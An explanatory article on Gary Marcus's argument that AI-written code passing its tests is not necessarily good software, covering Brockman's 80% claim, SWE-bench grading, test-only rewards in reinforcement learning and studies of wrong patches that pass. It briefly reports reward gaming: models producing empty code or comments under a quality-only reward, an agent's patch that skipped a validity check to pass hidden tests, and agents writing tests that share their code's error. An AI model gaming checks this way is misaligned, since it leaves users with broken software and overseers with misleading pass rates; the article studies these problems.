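# Gary Marcus's argument that AI code which passes its tests is not yet good software

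## What Brockman claimed and what Marcus replied

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until its output marks the task as done. By the spring of 2026, several large AI companies said such tools wrote most of their new code, and their executives publicly quoted percentages. On 1 May 2026 the technology news site TNW examined one of these figures, from Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of OpenAI. TNW contrasted it with Gary Marcus's argument that code which compiles and passes its tests is not yet good software. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, professor emeritus at New York University and long-standing critic of language models, endorsed that wording in his Substack newsletter the same day.

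### Brockman's 80%

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the 80% figure in a talk at AI Ascent, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's yearly event for founders and researchers. Alfred Lin, a partner at the firm, asked how startup founders should build when the next model may overtake their product, and Brockman told them to lean in. In the recording, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), he said that coding agents had gone from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code" over the course of December. TNW's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026), which credits Business Insider, instead reports that AI now writes roughly 80% of OpenAI's code.

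A claim about "your code" is different from a claim about OpenAI's own code. Brockman was speaking to a room of founders and seems to have used "your code" loosely, to mean what a programmer can get out of the tools. Benzinga's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* rendered it as "developer code". Brockman may have put a number on OpenAI's own code at another point in the talk. But the 20-to-80 jump was already a stock line of his. A month earlier, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that new models had gone from doing 20% of "your tasks" to about 80% (Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Since he used the same round numbers for both tasks and code, they are probably an impression of how far the tools had come rather than a count.

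Brockman had been vaguer about OpenAI's own code. When the host of the Knowledge Project podcast asked how much of it AI writes, Brockman answered, "it's hard to know what percent is not", according to the show's page, Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*.

TNW, writing on Friday 1 May, said the talk took place on "Thursday" and echoed the podcast. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) dates the event to Monday 20 April, and the video appeared on Thursday 30 April. Metacast's *Ai Goes Parabolic* (2026) dates the podcast episode's release to 22 April, two days after the talk. The dates don't affect the argument, but they mean there is no second, later statement from 30 April.

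### What a share of code measures

TNW noted that "80% of the code" could mean two things. AI tools may have produced 80% of the lines that programmers committed (saved into the company's code base), or AI may have had some part in 80% of the coding work, even if it only autocompleted a line or wrote a draft that a person then rewrote. TNW thought the remark "hard to know what percent is not" suggested the second meaning. That is debatable, because the remark would also fit a company where AI writes so much of the code that the exceptions are hard to find.

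An invented example shows how much the readings can differ. One team makes ten changes in a week, each 100 lines long. AI autocompletes 10 lines in each of six changes, and an agent writes all 100 lines in each of two others. AI contributes to 80% of the changes but writes only 260 of the 1,000 lines, or 26%. A second team also makes ten changes. Its programmers write eight by hand, at 25 lines each, and an agent writes two, at 400 lines each. Here AI contributes to only 20% of the changes but writes 800 of the 1,000 lines. Both teams could truthfully report 80%, the first by counting changes and the second by counting lines.

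Companies also count how many of their engineers use AI tools. According to Lenny's Podcast (2026), roughly 95% of engineers on OpenAI's API platform use Codex, the company's coding agent, but this figure doesn't measure how much of their code Codex writes.

Other companies' figures are somewhat better defined than Brockman's. Benzinga reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50%, and that engineers approve it. Anthropic's figures vary. TNW reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed 90% in 2025, with a target of 100% within months. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, Nolan (2026) reported a company-wide range of 70% to 90% in January 2026, and 100% for one lead engineer's own code.

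These shares are high, but they do not measure how much work AI has taken over or how much output has grown. If a person solves one problem in 100 lines and an agent solves an equally hard one in 400, AI has written 80% of the lines but solved only half of the problems. In *AI usage generates a fragile codebase*, Merz (2026) recalls that in his last months as an engineer at Meta he generated at least 90% of his code with AI, because that was the minimum for a decent performance rating, and that the amount of code he wrote did not even double. This is one man's account of an employer that had laid him off, but it shows how a share can rise simply because managers reward it. TNW cites a similar complaint from the machine learning engineer Han-Chung Lee, who holds that companies produce internal AI productivity numbers to hit adoption targets that no outsider can audit.

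TNW also cited two studies that found little return on AI in most companies. As TNW describes them, both concern corporate AI in general, so they are only loosely relevant to programming. A percentage of lines does not measure code quality, which is the subject of Marcus's reply.

### What Marcus said

Ana Maria Constantin's TNW article quotes Marcus directly, but the quotations are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at virtually any intellectual task. They come from a keynote at the Royal Society in London that TNW calls recent. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*, dates the keynote to October 2025 and the release of its video to March 2026.

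TNW gives Marcus's point about code without quotation marks, distinguishing a model whose code "compiles and passes the tests it was given" from one that produces "correct, secure, maintainable, well-architected software". Marcus used that sentence, in quotation marks, as the title of his post and called it "a paraphrased quote from me" (Marcus, in *A model that produces code which compiles and passes the tests*). So it is fair to hold him to the content, though the exact words may be Constantin's.

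In the article's next sentence, TNW adds in its own words that anyone can verify in seconds that code passes its tests, while good software takes the kind of judgement that has always been the bottleneck in engineering. Readers could easily credit this claim to Marcus, but it does not appear in his post. It is also a different sort of claim, about the time and judgement that checking takes, and it is a little too simple, because a large project's tests can run for hours and automatic scanners find some security flaws without anyone's judgement.

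The post is only a few sentences long. Marcus says that the title largely covers his view, thanks TNW for reporting a nuanced point correctly, and welcomes what he sees as rare realism from OpenAI. He explains in one line that next-word prediction works surprisingly well for writing code but less well for making it robust. He then warns coders, "especially vibe coders with little experience". Vibe coding means building software by prompting an AI and accepting its code largely without reading it. He multiplies the warning by ten, "if not 100x", for devotees of OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent.

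The post contains no data, and how much it needs them depends on how one reads the sentence. Few programmers would dispute it as a point of logic, since passing a set of tests does not establish that a program is secure or easy to change. One reader replied under the post that compiling and passing tests is a very low bar. But the remark about robustness also implies that the code models write falls short often enough that people should worry. That is an empirical claim, which experiments can test and which could be true of one generation of models and false of the next.

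Another comment under the post may explain why Marcus singled out the inexperienced. The commenter, chief software architect of an open-source messaging application, found that the AI duplicated code by default when it should have reused it. The architect said that by correcting nearly every proposal, they doubled or tripled their output with no loss of quality that they could see. They worried about programmers who could not tell which proposals to reject. This is one self-reported case, but in it the good code came from the model working with an expert who kept rejecting its proposals.

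### Whether Brockman conceded the point

Marcus also wrote that Brockman was "sorta kinda acknowledging" his point, but the grounds for this are thin. Right after Marcus's argument, TNW wrote that Brockman acknowledges the gap, and quoted him calling today's technology "very jagged". But Brockman had said this about a month earlier, in the interview with Kantrowitz, and not in response to Marcus. Buntz had already quoted it on 2 April. Kantrowitz had asked whether Brockman agreed with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that AGI had been achieved. Brockman answered that current models are superhuman at many tasks but still struggle with some very basic ones that people can do. He gave writing code as an example of what they do well, saying "AI can just do it".

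Brockman conceded that AI performs unevenly from one task to another. Marcus's complaint is about unevenness within a single task, where the code works but is badly built, and Brockman's comments on coding in the quotation go against that complaint.

Some of Brockman's other remarks come closer to Marcus's argument. In the same interview, he told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's earlier models had excelled at programming competitions but had never been exposed to a real company's code base, which is messier, though he thought OpenAI had since caught up with its competitors. He said that the field had become very good at training models "on tasks that could be measured", such as programming problems with a perfect verifier, and was still working to evaluate a wider range of tasks. He also insisted that people who use agents "cannot abdicate responsibility" for what the agents do. At AI Ascent, according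 to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026), he said that OpenAI makes sure a human is responsible for all the code it merges, in line with rules for AI-written code that he had published in February. OpenAI presumably expects that some changes will need to be stopped, but Brockman did not say how many.

On both occasions, Brockman also told an anecdote on the other side. One of his engineers had found the models useless for low-level systems work. The engineer then gave a newer model a design document and went to sleep. By morning the agent had built the system, measured where it ran slowly, and reworked it several times until it ran fast. TNW called the result "production quality"; Brockman said the engineer got exactly what he had been hoping to produce. The task was far harder than passing a handful of tests. But an agent can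 measure speed by running the program, so it could check whether each revision helped. There is no equally direct way to measure whether a colleague will understand the code next year.

### How code gets into a product

Compiling and testing, the two checks in Marcus's sentence, come early in the life of a piece of code. If an online shop wants to accept discount codes, a programmer or an agent writes a function, a small named piece of program, that takes an order and a discount code and returns the new price. A compiler translates the function into instructions a machine can run, and fails if the text breaks the rules of the language, for instance by using a name that nobody has defined. It doesn't check whether the function does what the shop wants, so a function that adds the discount to the price instead of subtracting it still compiles.

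Tests catch that sort of mistake. A test suite is a set of automatic checks that run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For example, a test might apply a 10% discount code to a €100 order and check that the total is €90. The suite also keeps tests from earlier work to catch regressions, where a later change breaks something that used to work. Its weakness is that it checks only the chosen inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 18 billion billion, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need more than 580 years to test them all. So programmers test a few cases and trust that the rest behave the same way.

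Next the author submits the change as a pull request, a proposal that others review before it goes in. A reviewer reads the code and considers things that tests don't check, such as whether a function for this already exists and whether the next person will understand the code. Seemann (2026) notes in *Releasing AI-generated software* that research seems to rank review among the more effective ways of catching bugs, but that errors still slip through. Review also takes time, and companies are trying to shorten it. According to Lenny's Podcast, OpenAI has cut code reviews from 10 to 15 minutes to 2 or 3.

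If the reviewers are satisfied, a maintainer, who decides which changes a project accepts, merges the pull request into the main version, and it reaches users with the next release. Other people then change the code over the following years, as the shop adds a second currency, a tax rule changes, and the original author leaves. A successful program spends most of its life in this stage, and the tests that the discount function passed on its first day cover very little of it.

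The four properties on Marcus's list can all be missing from a function that passed those tests:

- **Correct** software does what its users need on every input it will meet, including those that no test tries. If a customer applies a €20 voucher to a €15 order and the function returns minus €5, the shop owes the customer money.
- **Secure** software holds up against people who set out to misuse it. If the function pastes whatever the customer typed into a database command, an attacker can type a command of their own and read other customers' addresses. Tests that enter only honest discount codes will never reveal this.
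- **Maintainable** software is easy and safe to understand, correct and extend. Suppose the rule that discounts exclude gift cards sits in seven separate files. The shop changes the rule, and a programmer updates six.
- **Well-architected** software has a sound division into parts, with sensible dependencies between them. If the price calculation sits inside the code that draws the web page, all goes well until the shop wants a phone app, which needs the price without the page.

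Some of these problems are easier to test for than others. More and better tests would catch the voucher bug, and a tester who thinks like an attacker can write a test for the database trick. Maintainability and architecture are harder to test for because they concern changes that nobody has made yet. The program gives the right price today whether the gift-card rule is in one file or seven.

### How SWE-bench grades a change

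Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from benchmarks that check only whether code passes tests. The best known is SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that began in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a real case in which a user reported an issue, a programmer fixed it in a pull request that also added or changed tests, and the maintainers merged the fix.

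To turn this into a task, the benchmark's builders restore the project to its state before the fix. They run the tests on the old code and again on the code with the human fix, and keep two groups. "Fail to pass" tests fail before the fix and pass after it, so they check that the issue is gone. "Pass to pass" tests pass both times, so they check for regressions. The agent receives the text of the issue and the old code. It can usually run the project's existing tests, but it never sees the hidden tests, which came with the human fix, while it works.

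When the agent has finished, the benchmark applies its change, adds the hidden tests and runs both groups of tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. If 2 tests must start passing and 60 must keep passing, a change that passes 61 of the 62 scores nothing. The resolve rate is the share of tasks that an agent resolves, so an agent that resolves 400 of 500 tasks has a rate of 80%.

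SWE-bench is in one respect stricter than the situation Marcus describes, where the model passes "the tests it was given", because an agent cannot tailor its code to tests it has never seen. But the hidden tests are only those that one programmer chose to write for one fix, and the others check only behaviour that somebody had already decided to test. Nobody reviews the change or has to build on it afterwards. An agent that copies a forty-line function into a second file gets the same mark as one that calls the original, provided both sets of tests pass.

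## Why a model may learn to pass tests and not to design well

Marcus makes four separate claims in his sentence and the few lines under it. Each needs its own kind of evidence, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

### Four claims in one argument

Passing tests and being good software are different by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise. Even if a function has so few possible inputs that a test suite covers them all, the tests show only that the function is correct, not that anyone can safely change it.

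Experts could check the claim that AI code *often* passes its tests and is still bad software by comparing AI and human changes that passed the same tests, without knowing which were which. The claim would be doubtful if they found the AI's changes just as secure and just as easy to extend.

Marcus attributes models' failure to design software well to next-word prediction. All large language models start out by learning to predict the next word, so if this were the whole cause, they should all share the fault, and later training should matter little. It would count against his explanation if two copies of one model received different later training and then wrote code of different quality.

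Marcus's warning to vibe coders implies that inexperienced users are the most exposed. That is plausible, since the software architect who commented under his post got good code only by correcting nearly every proposal. The claim would be wrong if experts' AI-assisted code were no better than novices', perhaps because experts had stopped reading it or because it no longer needed correcting. Asking the model for clean code seems to help novices little. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested such instructions on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of Google's Gemma 4. When models were given a single request per task, automatic analysers flagged more maintainability problems in every model's code with the instructions than without them. Most of the tasks were single Python functions, so the result may not apply to agents working in a large project.

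Human code can also pass its tests and be bad. In *We're all bad at writing software*, Rašić (2026) defends AI code by arguing that people are no more trustworthy. In Rašić's view, programmers are so bad at writing software that they rely on type checkers, tests and restrictive languages, and good software comes from following such practices diligently rather than from talent. So if 30% of an agent's changes were badly built, we would learn little from that figure until someone had measured the same rate for people doing the same tasks under the same checks.

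Kadam cites a comparison by Paul and colleagues of Java code from Gemini Pro, ChatGPT, Codex and Falcon with professionally written solutions. Every model's code had more code smells (patterns such as duplication or very long functions that often signal trouble later), and the gap grew as the tasks got harder. It is easy to read too much into such comparisons, because those models are several generations old and a professional's reference solution is a higher standard than what an average programmer produces on a deadline.

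### What next-word prediction teaches

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model receives text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that came next gets a higher probability. Much of the text is code that people wrote, so the model learns, for example, that "discount" is likely to follow "total = price -".

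This procedure never runs the code, so it doesn't directly reward code that works, or favour code that merely passes tests. It teaches the model to imitate human code, which contains a good deal of design, such as sensible names, reused functions and a division into files. A perfect imitator of good engineers would write well-designed software, though it would presumably continue a messy file in the same messy style.

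Next-word prediction alone should therefore produce code roughly as good as the human code it resembles. The code should be worst where the right continuation depends on something missing from the model's input, such as a function in another file that already does the job. That is a reasonable version of Marcus's point about robustness, but it does not explain why a model would be better at passing tests than at design. The training that comes after next-word prediction is a likelier explanation.

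### A reward for passing tests

After pretraining, developers usually put coding models through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *CodeLift* (2026), by Xu, Zhu and colleagues, calls an all-or-nothing score from tests a standard recipe for software agents. *SWE-Master* (2026) starts from its simplest form, with the same two groups of tests as SWE-bench:

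r = 1 if every test passes, and r = 0 otherwise.

With this reward alone, an agent that used up its budget received no reward, even for partial progress, and training eventually collapsed. *SWE-Master* therefore also tests the unfinished work of such agents and adjusts the reward according to why each attempt stopped. Neither change is based on how the code is designed.

Suppose the task is to write the shop's discount function, and the tests check that a €100 order costs €90 with the code SPRING10, €75 with STAFF25 and €100 with an unknown code. One attempt produces this:

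```python
RATES = {"SPRING10": 10, "STAFF25": 25}

def discounted(price, code):
    return price * (100 - RATES.get(code, 0)) / 100
```

Another produces this:

```python
def discounted(price, code):
    if code == "SPRING10":
        result = price * 90 / 100
        return result
    if code == "STAFF25":
        temp = price * 25
        temp = temp / 100
        result = price - temp
        return result
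    if code != "SPRING10" and code != "STAFF25":
        return price
```

Both versions pass all three tests. To add a third discount code to the clean version, a programmer adds one entry to the list at the top. In the tangled version, a programmer might naturally add a new branch at the bottom, where it would never run because the branch above it catches every unfamiliar code and returns the full price.

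The clean and the tangled program both receive a reward of 1. Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several attempts at the same task against one another. In a simple variant, each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt scores +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. Both programs therefore score +0.75, and training reinforces them equally. More of this training can't teach the model to distinguish them, because the scores depend only on which attempts pass.

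This shows only that the reward does not depend on design. A model that wrote mostly clean code after pretraining would get no extra reward just for writing messier code. Training would make its designs worse only if some untidy habits also raised the chance of passing, as adding a special case or rewriting more of the code might.

In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) looked for such an effect. They trained three models from Alibaba's Qwen family to repair programs that each had one faulty line. One copy of each model received only the test reward. Another also received a reward for precision, the share of edited lines that the repair needed. They then tested all the models on 1,205 new faulty programs. They also asked the models to "fix" 1,512 correct programs, where the right response was to change nothing.

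| Model | Training | Faulty programs repaired | Precision | Lines edited | Correct programs left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | before | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% |
| | tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% |
| | tests and precision | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | before | 41.2% | 43.9% | 13.7 | 36.6% |
| | tests only | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 | 30.7% |
| | tests and precision | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% |
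| Qwen3.6-27B | before | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% |
| | tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% |
| | tests and precision | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% |

Training on tests alone made all three models better at repair but less precise, and they changed correct code more often. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the test reward teaches a model to edit more, and the smallest model's average edit did grow from about 4 lines to 8 on the training tasks. But the harm was limited on the new programs. The two smaller models edited slightly fewer lines than before, and all three broke fewer of the correct programs even though they changed more of them.

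The comparison between the copies matters most for Marcus's causal claim. They had the same pretraining, so the reward, not next-word prediction, accounts for the difference between 30% and 65% precision. But precision is only a small part of good design, and the experiment needed a known correct repair for every task, which a real project doesn't have. The comparison with frontier models included GPT-5.6 Sol, at 61.5% precision, but none of OpenAI's GPT-6 series.

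### Rewards for more than passing

Reinforcement learning can use human preferences as well as tests. Developers show people two answers to the same request, train a second model to predict which one they prefer, and use its predictions as a reward. People can favour readable code, but a rater who sees only a snippet cannot tell whether the project already contains a function for the job. Preferences also introduce distortions. Kadam cites work by Singhal and colleagues, who found that the gains from this kind of training came largely from longer answers, though they did not study code quality.

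Automatic analysers are a cheaper way to judge code quality. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) built one that looks for flaws such as unused code, overly complex functions and hard-coded passwords. Each flaw adds between 0.5 and 10 points to a total W, depending on its severity, and the quality score is 1/(1 + W). The training reward was based 50% on this score, 30% on the share of tests passed and 20% on correct formatting. In 159 blind comparisons, human experts preferred the code from the quality-trained version of Qwen 2.5 3B 78.6% of the time. That model also passed more tests than a copy trained without the quality score.

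The smallest model in the experiment, OLMo 2 1B, also improved its quality score, but its test score fell from 0.305 to 0.217. The formula may partly explain the drop. An empty program has no flaws, so it could earn up to 0.7, while a working program with one serious flaw would earn about 0.58. Kadam reports that in another experiment, where quality was the only reward, the model learned to produce empty code or only comments. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) likewise combines its analyser with unit tests, because optimising for quality alone led to gaming. Robeyns and Aitchison's models were also tiny by the standards of late 2026, and their 200 training problems were short Python exercises.

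The experiment closest to Marcus's complaint is on a much larger scale. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi with 310 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). Tests still decided which attempts passed. A second model with access to the whole project then compared and ranked the passing attempts. It judged whether each solution fixed the cause of the problem, changed the right places, avoided unnecessary edits, left other behaviour intact and followed the project's conventions.

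The ranking moves credit from worse solutions to better ones without changing the total. If the clean program ranks first among the four passing discount functions and the tangled one ranks last, Dong and colleagues' settings might give them weights of 1 and 0.4, with 0.9 and 0.85 for the two in between. After rescaling, the clean program's credit rises from +0.75 to about +0.95 and the tangled one's falls from +0.75 to about +0.38, so training now favours the clean one.

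After 28 training steps, the model trained this way solved 62.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, against 50.2% for a copy trained on tests alone. That gap overstates the method's benefit, because the test-only copy had reached 58.5% at step 20 and was getting worse. On a sample of 30 tasks, a blinded Claude Opus 5 gave the first model's solutions an average quality score of 4.03 out of 5, against 3.70 for the test-only copy's. Claude used the same five criteria that the training had rewarded, and no human reviewers took part, so the result shows that a model can learn to meet a written standard of quality, but not whether a project's maintainers would notice the improvement. Dong and colleagues also used the method in the full training of Xiaomi's larger MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but without a comparison copy.

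Kadam's results are a reason for caution about such gains. He compared fine-tuning for quality with a simple baseline, in which each model wrote several solutions and he kept the one that ranked best, mainly on analyser results. Fine-tuning beat this baseline only on the number of problems found by the analysers used in training, not on the code's complexity or another model's rating of it.

Training still relies mainly on tests because each alternative has a weakness. The Qwen Team (2026) writes in *The Verification Horizon* that unit tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but "cover only a thin layer of intent". Model judges capture more of what people want, but only until the model in training gets good enough to exploit them, and human experts can't review millions of attempts. Even a reward that goes beyond tests may give little weight to design. In the *Orchard*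 (2026) rubric, the quality of the fix counts for 15% of the score, and how well the agent tested its own work counts for the other 85%.

These published recipes come mostly from universities and Chinese companies, so they do not show what OpenAI or Anthropic reward. Brockman said the field had become very good at training on tasks that could be measured, which fits an emphasis on tests, but he also said it was working on the rest. Across thirteen models current in October 2026, Kadam found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code by default. All of these models began with next-word prediction, so it is at best an incomplete explanation for a fault that varies this much among them.

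### Marcus on Claude Code

Marcus thinks today's coding agents are more than next-word predictors. In a post about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, he called it "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM" and argued that it was not a pure language model (Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*). His evidence was leaked source code, which included a 3,167-line core built largely from if-then rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. To Marcus, this made Claude Code "neurosymbolic", meaning it combines a neural network, which learns patterns from data, with symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules. He has argued for decades that AI needs both.

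He also told a reader of his newsletter that it would be intellectually dishonest to deny that coders get value from these tools, but he stood by his earlier warnings, including an essay on the security of coding agents. His position on 1 May was therefore narrower than a general dismissal of AI coding. On X later that month, Marcus (2026) described Claude Code as "categorically *not* a victory for pure LLMs", and two weeks afterwards Marcus (2026) wrote that he saw the industry's turn to such tools as vindication. By the autumn he was mostly writing about other things, and none of the post titles from mid-October to November in the archive of his newsletter, *Marcus on AI* (2026), concerns code quality.

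Every AI product has ordinary program code around its model. A chatbot's website checks passwords with explicit rules, and a commenter under the Claude Code post noted that OpenAI was already filtering GPT-3's output by simple string matching. If all such code makes a system neurosymbolic, the term applies to language-model products from the start and so doesn't explain why Claude Code was better than what came before. A stricter definition would include only systems whose symbolic part does some of the reasoning. AlphaGeometry, which Marcus puts in the same category as Claude Code, meets that definition because a neural network suggests additions to a diagram and a logic engine derives the proof. In Claude Code, the model decides what to change, and most of the surrounding program carries out its commands. Marcus also says that Claude Code is better because of its symbolic code and not because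 of scale, but he doesn't compare the same model with and without that code.

In a footnote, Marcus called the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess". This makes Claude Code a good example of his argument, because it works and he admires it, but its core would be hard to change safely. The post does not establish whether a person or a model wrote that core.

He is more convincing when he says that an agent which runs code relies on a symbolic system for an important part of the work. A compiler and a test suite follow exact rules, and they catch mistakes that the model would otherwise leave in. But he also calls these two checks insufficient. An agent that keeps revising its code until it passes both will get better at passing them, but the tangled discount function would pass them too.

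## How incorrect code passes its tests

A test suite only samples a program's behaviour, so even a single line of code can pass every test and still be wrong. This function is meant to recognise leap years, and it returns true whenever the year divides by 4:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

A leap-year function that checks only whether a year is divisible by 4 returns true for 2000, 2020 and 2024 and false for 2023, so it passes a suite that tests those four years. But a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so the function wrongly returns true for 1900 and 2100. The suite misses this error because the only century year it tests is 2000, which is divisible by 400.

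The function is wrong for three years in every 400, so it is right for 99.25% of years. Testing four years picked at random would expose the mistake only about 3% of the time (1 − 0.9925⁴), and it would take 93 random picks to have a better than even chance of finding it. A programmer who knows the rule about centuries needs only one test, for 1900, but would probably not have written the function this way.

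Correct code usually passes its tests, so a failure is a good reason to look for a bug, though sometimes the test is at fault. A pass is much weaker evidence that the code is correct.

### Where tests fall short

Sometimes the tests never run the faulty code. Suppose another version of the function has a separate branch for years ending in 00, and that branch always returns false. Tests that use only 2020, 2023 and 2024 never run that branch, so they miss the wrong answer for 2000. Programmers look for such gaps with coverage tools, which record the lines that a test suite runs. But full coverage is a weak guarantee, since a single test covers 100% of the one-line function.

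Tests can also run faulty code without checking enough of its behavior to expose the fault. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a case from SymPy, a mathematics library. In one mode, trying to create an ordinary point produced an error that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates. The human fix repaired the check that produced the error. A coding agent called CodeStory instead submitted a patch (a proposed change to the code) that skipped the check in that mode. This removed the error and passed the hidden tests, but SymPy then accepted points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

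In other cases the description of the task leaves something out. If a manager writes "leap years come every four years", the one-line function follows that rule and passes any tests based on it. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from the security firm Trail of Bits, has a subtler example. When asked to translate a C function that adds 1 to a whole number into Python, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all gave the obvious one-line answer. But whole numbers in C have a maximum, and the language does not define what happens beyond it, while in Python they keep growing. Whether the translation is a mistake depends on whether the rest of the program relied on what one particular compiler did at the maximum, which the function alone doesn't show.

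Finally, the agent that wrote the code may also write the tests. An agent that treats every fourth year as a leap year can write a test that expects 1900 to be a leap year, which it was not. The incorrect code passes that test, and the test will fail once someone corrects the function. De Moura (2026), the creator of the proof language Lean, makes the general point in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that testing won't find an error if the tests and the code share the same wrong assumption.

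### How often wrong patches pass

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched for wrong patches among those that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI had engineers screen for quality in 2024. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents at the end of 2025. Then they built a tougher test suite for each task, using OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the new tests.

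The researchers began by looking for untested code. They gave GPT-5 the issue, the human fix and the tests that came with it, and had it write more tests, including some for unusual cases. GPT-5 then loosened any test that depended on incidental details of the human fix, such as an exact error message. Next, the researchers used program slicing to find the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. A coverage tool showed which of these lines no test had run, and GPT-5 wrote tests to reach them.

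They then tested their own tests. A model altered the human fix to produce "mutants", which were meant to be plausible patches with a subtle mistake that still passed the original tests. Three models voted on whether each mutant was wrong or just a different way of writing the same fix. When a wrong mutant passed the new suite, GPT-5 wrote a test to reject it. When a correct one failed, GPT-5 loosened the test that had rejected it. For example, if the human fix were the full leap-year rule, the one-line function would be a good mutant. It passes the tests for 2000, 2020, 2023 and 2024, but a new test for 1900 would reject it.

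The new suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. They caught at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks, lowered the agents' scores by an average of 14.6 percentage points and changed the rank of all 30. These were the top five:

| Agent | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 | 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 | 1 |
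| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3 | 8 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4 | 3 |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 5 | 6 |

Most of the drop came from trying more cases. GPT-5's first batch of extra tests lowered scores by 10.3 points on average. Tests aimed at lines that had never run lowered them by one more point, and the mutants by another 3.3. Yu and colleagues also read 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed an unusual one.

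Some of the rejections are open to dispute. In one task, the web framework Django had to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test tried only the password "secret". Yu and colleagues added a test with a password that wasn't text, such as a number, and 25 patches failed because they didn't convert it to text. The human fix converted it, but the issue, at least as the paper summarises it, didn't mention such passwords, so one could call either the patches wrong or the issue incomplete.

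Yu and colleagues also checked the new suites by hand and found that in 53 tasks the tests still depended on details of the human fix. They corrected those tests before reporting the 19.8%. Without those tasks, the suites still reject 1,683 patches, or about 15%, so the main finding holds. But the patches are all from 2025 or earlier, and the rate for models of late 2026 may be quite different. There is also no human rate for comparison, because the human fix served as the standard of correctness.

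A February 2026 survey of the SWE-bench leaderboards, Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, cites two earlier estimates:

- Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, read 251 passing patches by an agent based on GPT-4 and judged 32 of them, or 12.75%, incorrect. They judged a further 14.7% incomplete. The 19.8% in SWE-ABS includes both kinds.
- Wang and colleagues found that 7.8% of the passing patches from three later agents failed tests that the projects' own developers had already written. SWE-bench had missed this because it ran only the test files that the human fix had changed.

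These figures and the 19.8% don't show whether agents got better or worse between 2024 and 2026, because each team looked for mistakes in a different way, and the method strongly affects the share of wrong patches found. Wang and colleagues' estimate, for example, rose to 11% when they also counted patches that passed all the developers' tests but behaved wrongly when compared with the human fix.

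### Tests that reject correct code

Correct code can also fail a benchmark's tests. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a date field in Django crashed when somebody submitted an enormous year. The hidden test passes only if the repaired code returns "0-0-0", a value that does not appear in the issue describing the bug. A fix that returns the submitted values, as Django already did for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

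Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, call tests overspecified if they would reject a reasonable correct fix. They had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judge whether every such fix would pass. Both models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. On tasks where the answer was already known, the pair caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

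Aggarwal and Hu checked these judgements by running code. They took 2,186 failed patches for flagged tasks from the top 30 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Each patch had failed only the tests of the new behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the test requirements that the issue had not specified. Aggarwal and Hu kept a loosened test only if the unrepaired program still failed it, the human fix passed it, and the patches that had originally passed still did. With the loosened tests, 1,331 of the failed patches (61%) passed.

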